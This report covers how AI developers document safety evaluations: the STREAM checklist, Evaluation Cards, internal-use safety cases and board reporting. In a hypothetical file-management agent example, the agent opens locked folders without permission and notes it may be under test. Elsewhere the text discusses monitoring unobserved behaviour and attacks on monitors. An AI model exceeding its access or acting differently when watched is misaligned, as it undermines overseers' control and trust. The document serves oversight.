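Several groups have developed checklists for reporting AI tests. Researchers published one of these, STREAM, in 2025 after consulting governments, academics and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of abilities that could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria address the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, performance, comparisons and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

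Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least some of the information, and for 8 of those, at least one gave all of it. Each report did much worse on its own. Anthropic's at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google DeepMind's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another.

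No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

The comparison also shows how missing information can hide risk. Google DeepMind reported no human scores for its six tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts took a harder version than the model did.

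The o3 report contains a clearer case of masking. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that this dangerous ability had not grown. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question, which may have been close to saturation. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but the company could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

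These reports came from companies that were unusually open about such tests, and they were published before STREAM, so the results may not describe current practice. The three researchers helped write the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that others might disagree with some of their judgements. STREAM does not cover red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people. A developer could meet every criterion with a test too easy to reveal a danger, though a careful reader would have enough detail to notice this.

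### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger project that automatically checks published results. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It is separate from the similarly named EvalCards of Dhar and colleagues.

At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers gave essentially none.

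Repeating a test matters because results often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of comparable scores from more than one organisation, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, and the field for a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark. Some of these gaps may come from the system's sources, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record of how they work. An empty field also does not prove that nobody made a plan.

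Reuel and colleagues give "adequacy not rigor" as the key limitation of their completeness score, which measures whether documentation exists, not whether the test is good. A fully documented test of ten easy questions could score 100%, while a demanding but poorly documented test might score 20%. If a regulator required a score of 90%, companies could reach it by adding documentation without improving their tests. The project assigns no grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness, which reduces the incentive to do this but also puts less pressure on developers to disclose more.

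### Reports on models that only the company uses

A company's most dangerous model may be one it has not released. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover models the company has deployed externally, but they cover models it uses internally only "in some cases".

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. The standard covers models that act harmfully on their own and employees who misuse or steal models. For both, the developer would have to present evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

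| Question about a model | Examples of evidence | How well the argument lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could it do serious harm without detection? | Scores on hacking and research tasks | Weakens as models improve |
| Motive: is it inclined to? | Its behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored | Becomes more important over time |
| Opportunity: would it get the chance? | Its permissions, and attacks on the company's monitors | Strongest when the company keeps testing its controls |

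Some of the proposed evidence comes from ordinary business records, such as a company's spending on running AI models for research compared with its spending on researchers' salaries. These figures are harder to present selectively than a benchmark score, because the company's accountants need them anyway.

Developers would report every three months, and also within 14 days if the previous safety case no longer held, for example because a new model was more capable or a serious incident had surprised the company. A routine report could mostly reaffirm the last one, which would limit the work. But the company decides whether its own safety case still holds, so a manager who wants to avoid extra work can conclude that it does.

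The proposal also lets risk grow unnoticed, because Delaney and colleagues ask a company to show that its internal model is not meaningfully riskier than AI systems already available to the public. Suppose each new internal model is 20% riskier than the last public one, and the company considers this acceptable and releases the model. After six rounds, the risk has roughly tripled, although every comparison looked reassuring. Quarterly reports are meant to catch small changes that add up, but they would also need to compare the current risk with a fixed starting point.

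### From a table of scores to a safety case

A table of scores leaves readers to work out what the scores mean for safety. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case starts with the conclusion that a system is safe enough and sets out what must be true for that conclusion to hold.

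*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given deployment context, and that context matters as much as the test scores. Suppose a company claims that its file-management agent will cause fewer than two permanent file losses a month. It argues that customers give the agent at most 50,000 tasks a month, that the agent wrongly deletes something in at most 1.4% of them, and that backups fail for at most 1 in 500 wrongful deletions. Together, these limits allow up to 1.4 permanent losses a month. If use doubles, the figure rises to 2.8 and the company can no longer support its claim, even though every test score is the same.

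A safety case is an argument by a company that wants approval, and it can look stronger than it is. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 1 harmful action in 1,000 gets through. But if 5% of harmful actions exploit a weakness all three share, about 1 in 20 gets through. An overseer should therefore ask the company for evidence that its safeguards fail independently.

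OpenAI adopted the idea after the summer's incidents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argued that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

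The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express reports that they include attacking the company's own isolated environments to find gaps, and monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. They do not cover how a model is used after training, inside or outside the company.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, according to NDTV. On 18 November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It accepted that this slows releases. It said its safety advisory group and a board committee "may" review or oversee the decisions, which does not commit it to involving them every time. An overseer would learn more from reading one of these safety cases than from knowing that they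 exist.

### Rewriting a summary for the board

Imagine that the file company's directors receive this summary:

> The new agent makes half as many wrongful deletions as the old one. It caused no permanent loss of files in 3,000 safety tests.

Both sentences are true. A report that follows the practices might read like this:

> The new agent is less likely to delete something wrongly on each task, but total wrongful deletions have probably risen from 200 to 500 a month because customers now give it 50,000 tasks a month, up from 10,000. We had forecast 30,000. The new agent wrongly deleted something in 30 of 3,000 tests. That is 1.0%, and the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, or 700 deletions a month. The old agent's rate on the same tests was 2.0%. We reported 1.6% for it last quarter, using an easier test. No test caused a permanent loss, but 3,000 tests cannot rule out 50 losses a month.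 Customers have reported three since launch, including one firm's payroll records. Before testing, we set two conditions for launch. The agent met the one on deletions but failed the one on access, because it opened locked folders without permission in 9 of 1,000 tests, up from 3. We abandoned a test of day-long sessions after a software fault, and have not tested whether the agent sends files to the wrong people. The test folders were tidier than most customers' folders. In 12% of the deletion tests, the agent mentioned that it might be in a test. It wrongly deleted something in 1.1% of the others. Two of our five safety engineers want to stop adding business customers until we finish the long-session test. The other three disagree, because backups restore nearly all deleted files.

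A director can read this in a couple of minutes. Unlike the original, it also gives the board a decision to make about whether to keep adding business customers.

The board should still question the new version. If both agents were equally likely to open locked folders, chance alone would produce a split of 9 to 3 or worse about 7% of the time, so the board could reasonably ask for a larger test before concluding that the agent has become worse. It should also ask why the company launched an agent that had failed one of its conditions.

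Most of the extra work is getting usage figures from the sales team and rerunning the old agent. The company could still mislead the board by setting easy conditions or leaving out a fourth test, but it would have to make a false or incomplete statement about a specific item, which an auditor could check.

### Secrecy, length and candour

Fuller reports can help attackers, for example by listing hazards that nobody is measuring. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive details from a sample question, such as the name of the pathogen. A developer can also show sensitive details to an independent third party, who then confirms publicly that the testing followed good practice, and STREAM gives credit for this.

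Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because a description of access controls could guide a malicious employee. They also want companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the companies' publications. These arrangements protect secrets, but readers have to trust the regulator or a third party.

A long report can hide bad news as effectively as a short one. Dhar and colleagues note that technical language makes reports hard for non-experts to understand. The summary view in Evaluation Cards addresses this with fixed headings for what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. It also reports missing settings in plain language: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

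Boards could use the same approach, with a one-page summary in a fixed format and the details attached. The format should require the summary to include the worst result and the largest change in exposure, because directors often read nothing else. The person whose launch depends on the summary should not write it.

The objection that candour can put a company at a disadvantage is harder to answer. A company that reports 12 incidents may look worse than a rival that reports none only because it barely monitors its models. Investors and journalists may punish the honest company, and other companies will learn to disclose less.

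Overseers can reduce selective reporting by requiring every developer to report the same items, so that omissions are visible. They can also account for monitoring coverage whenever they compare incident counts, and penalise a late or missing report more heavily than a prompt report of a near miss. A serious incident should still have consequences, such as a pause or a tighter limit on use, even if the company reported it promptly. Some developers will therefore always have a reason not to report incidents, so overseers will still need inspections and protected ways for employees to report what a company leaves out.
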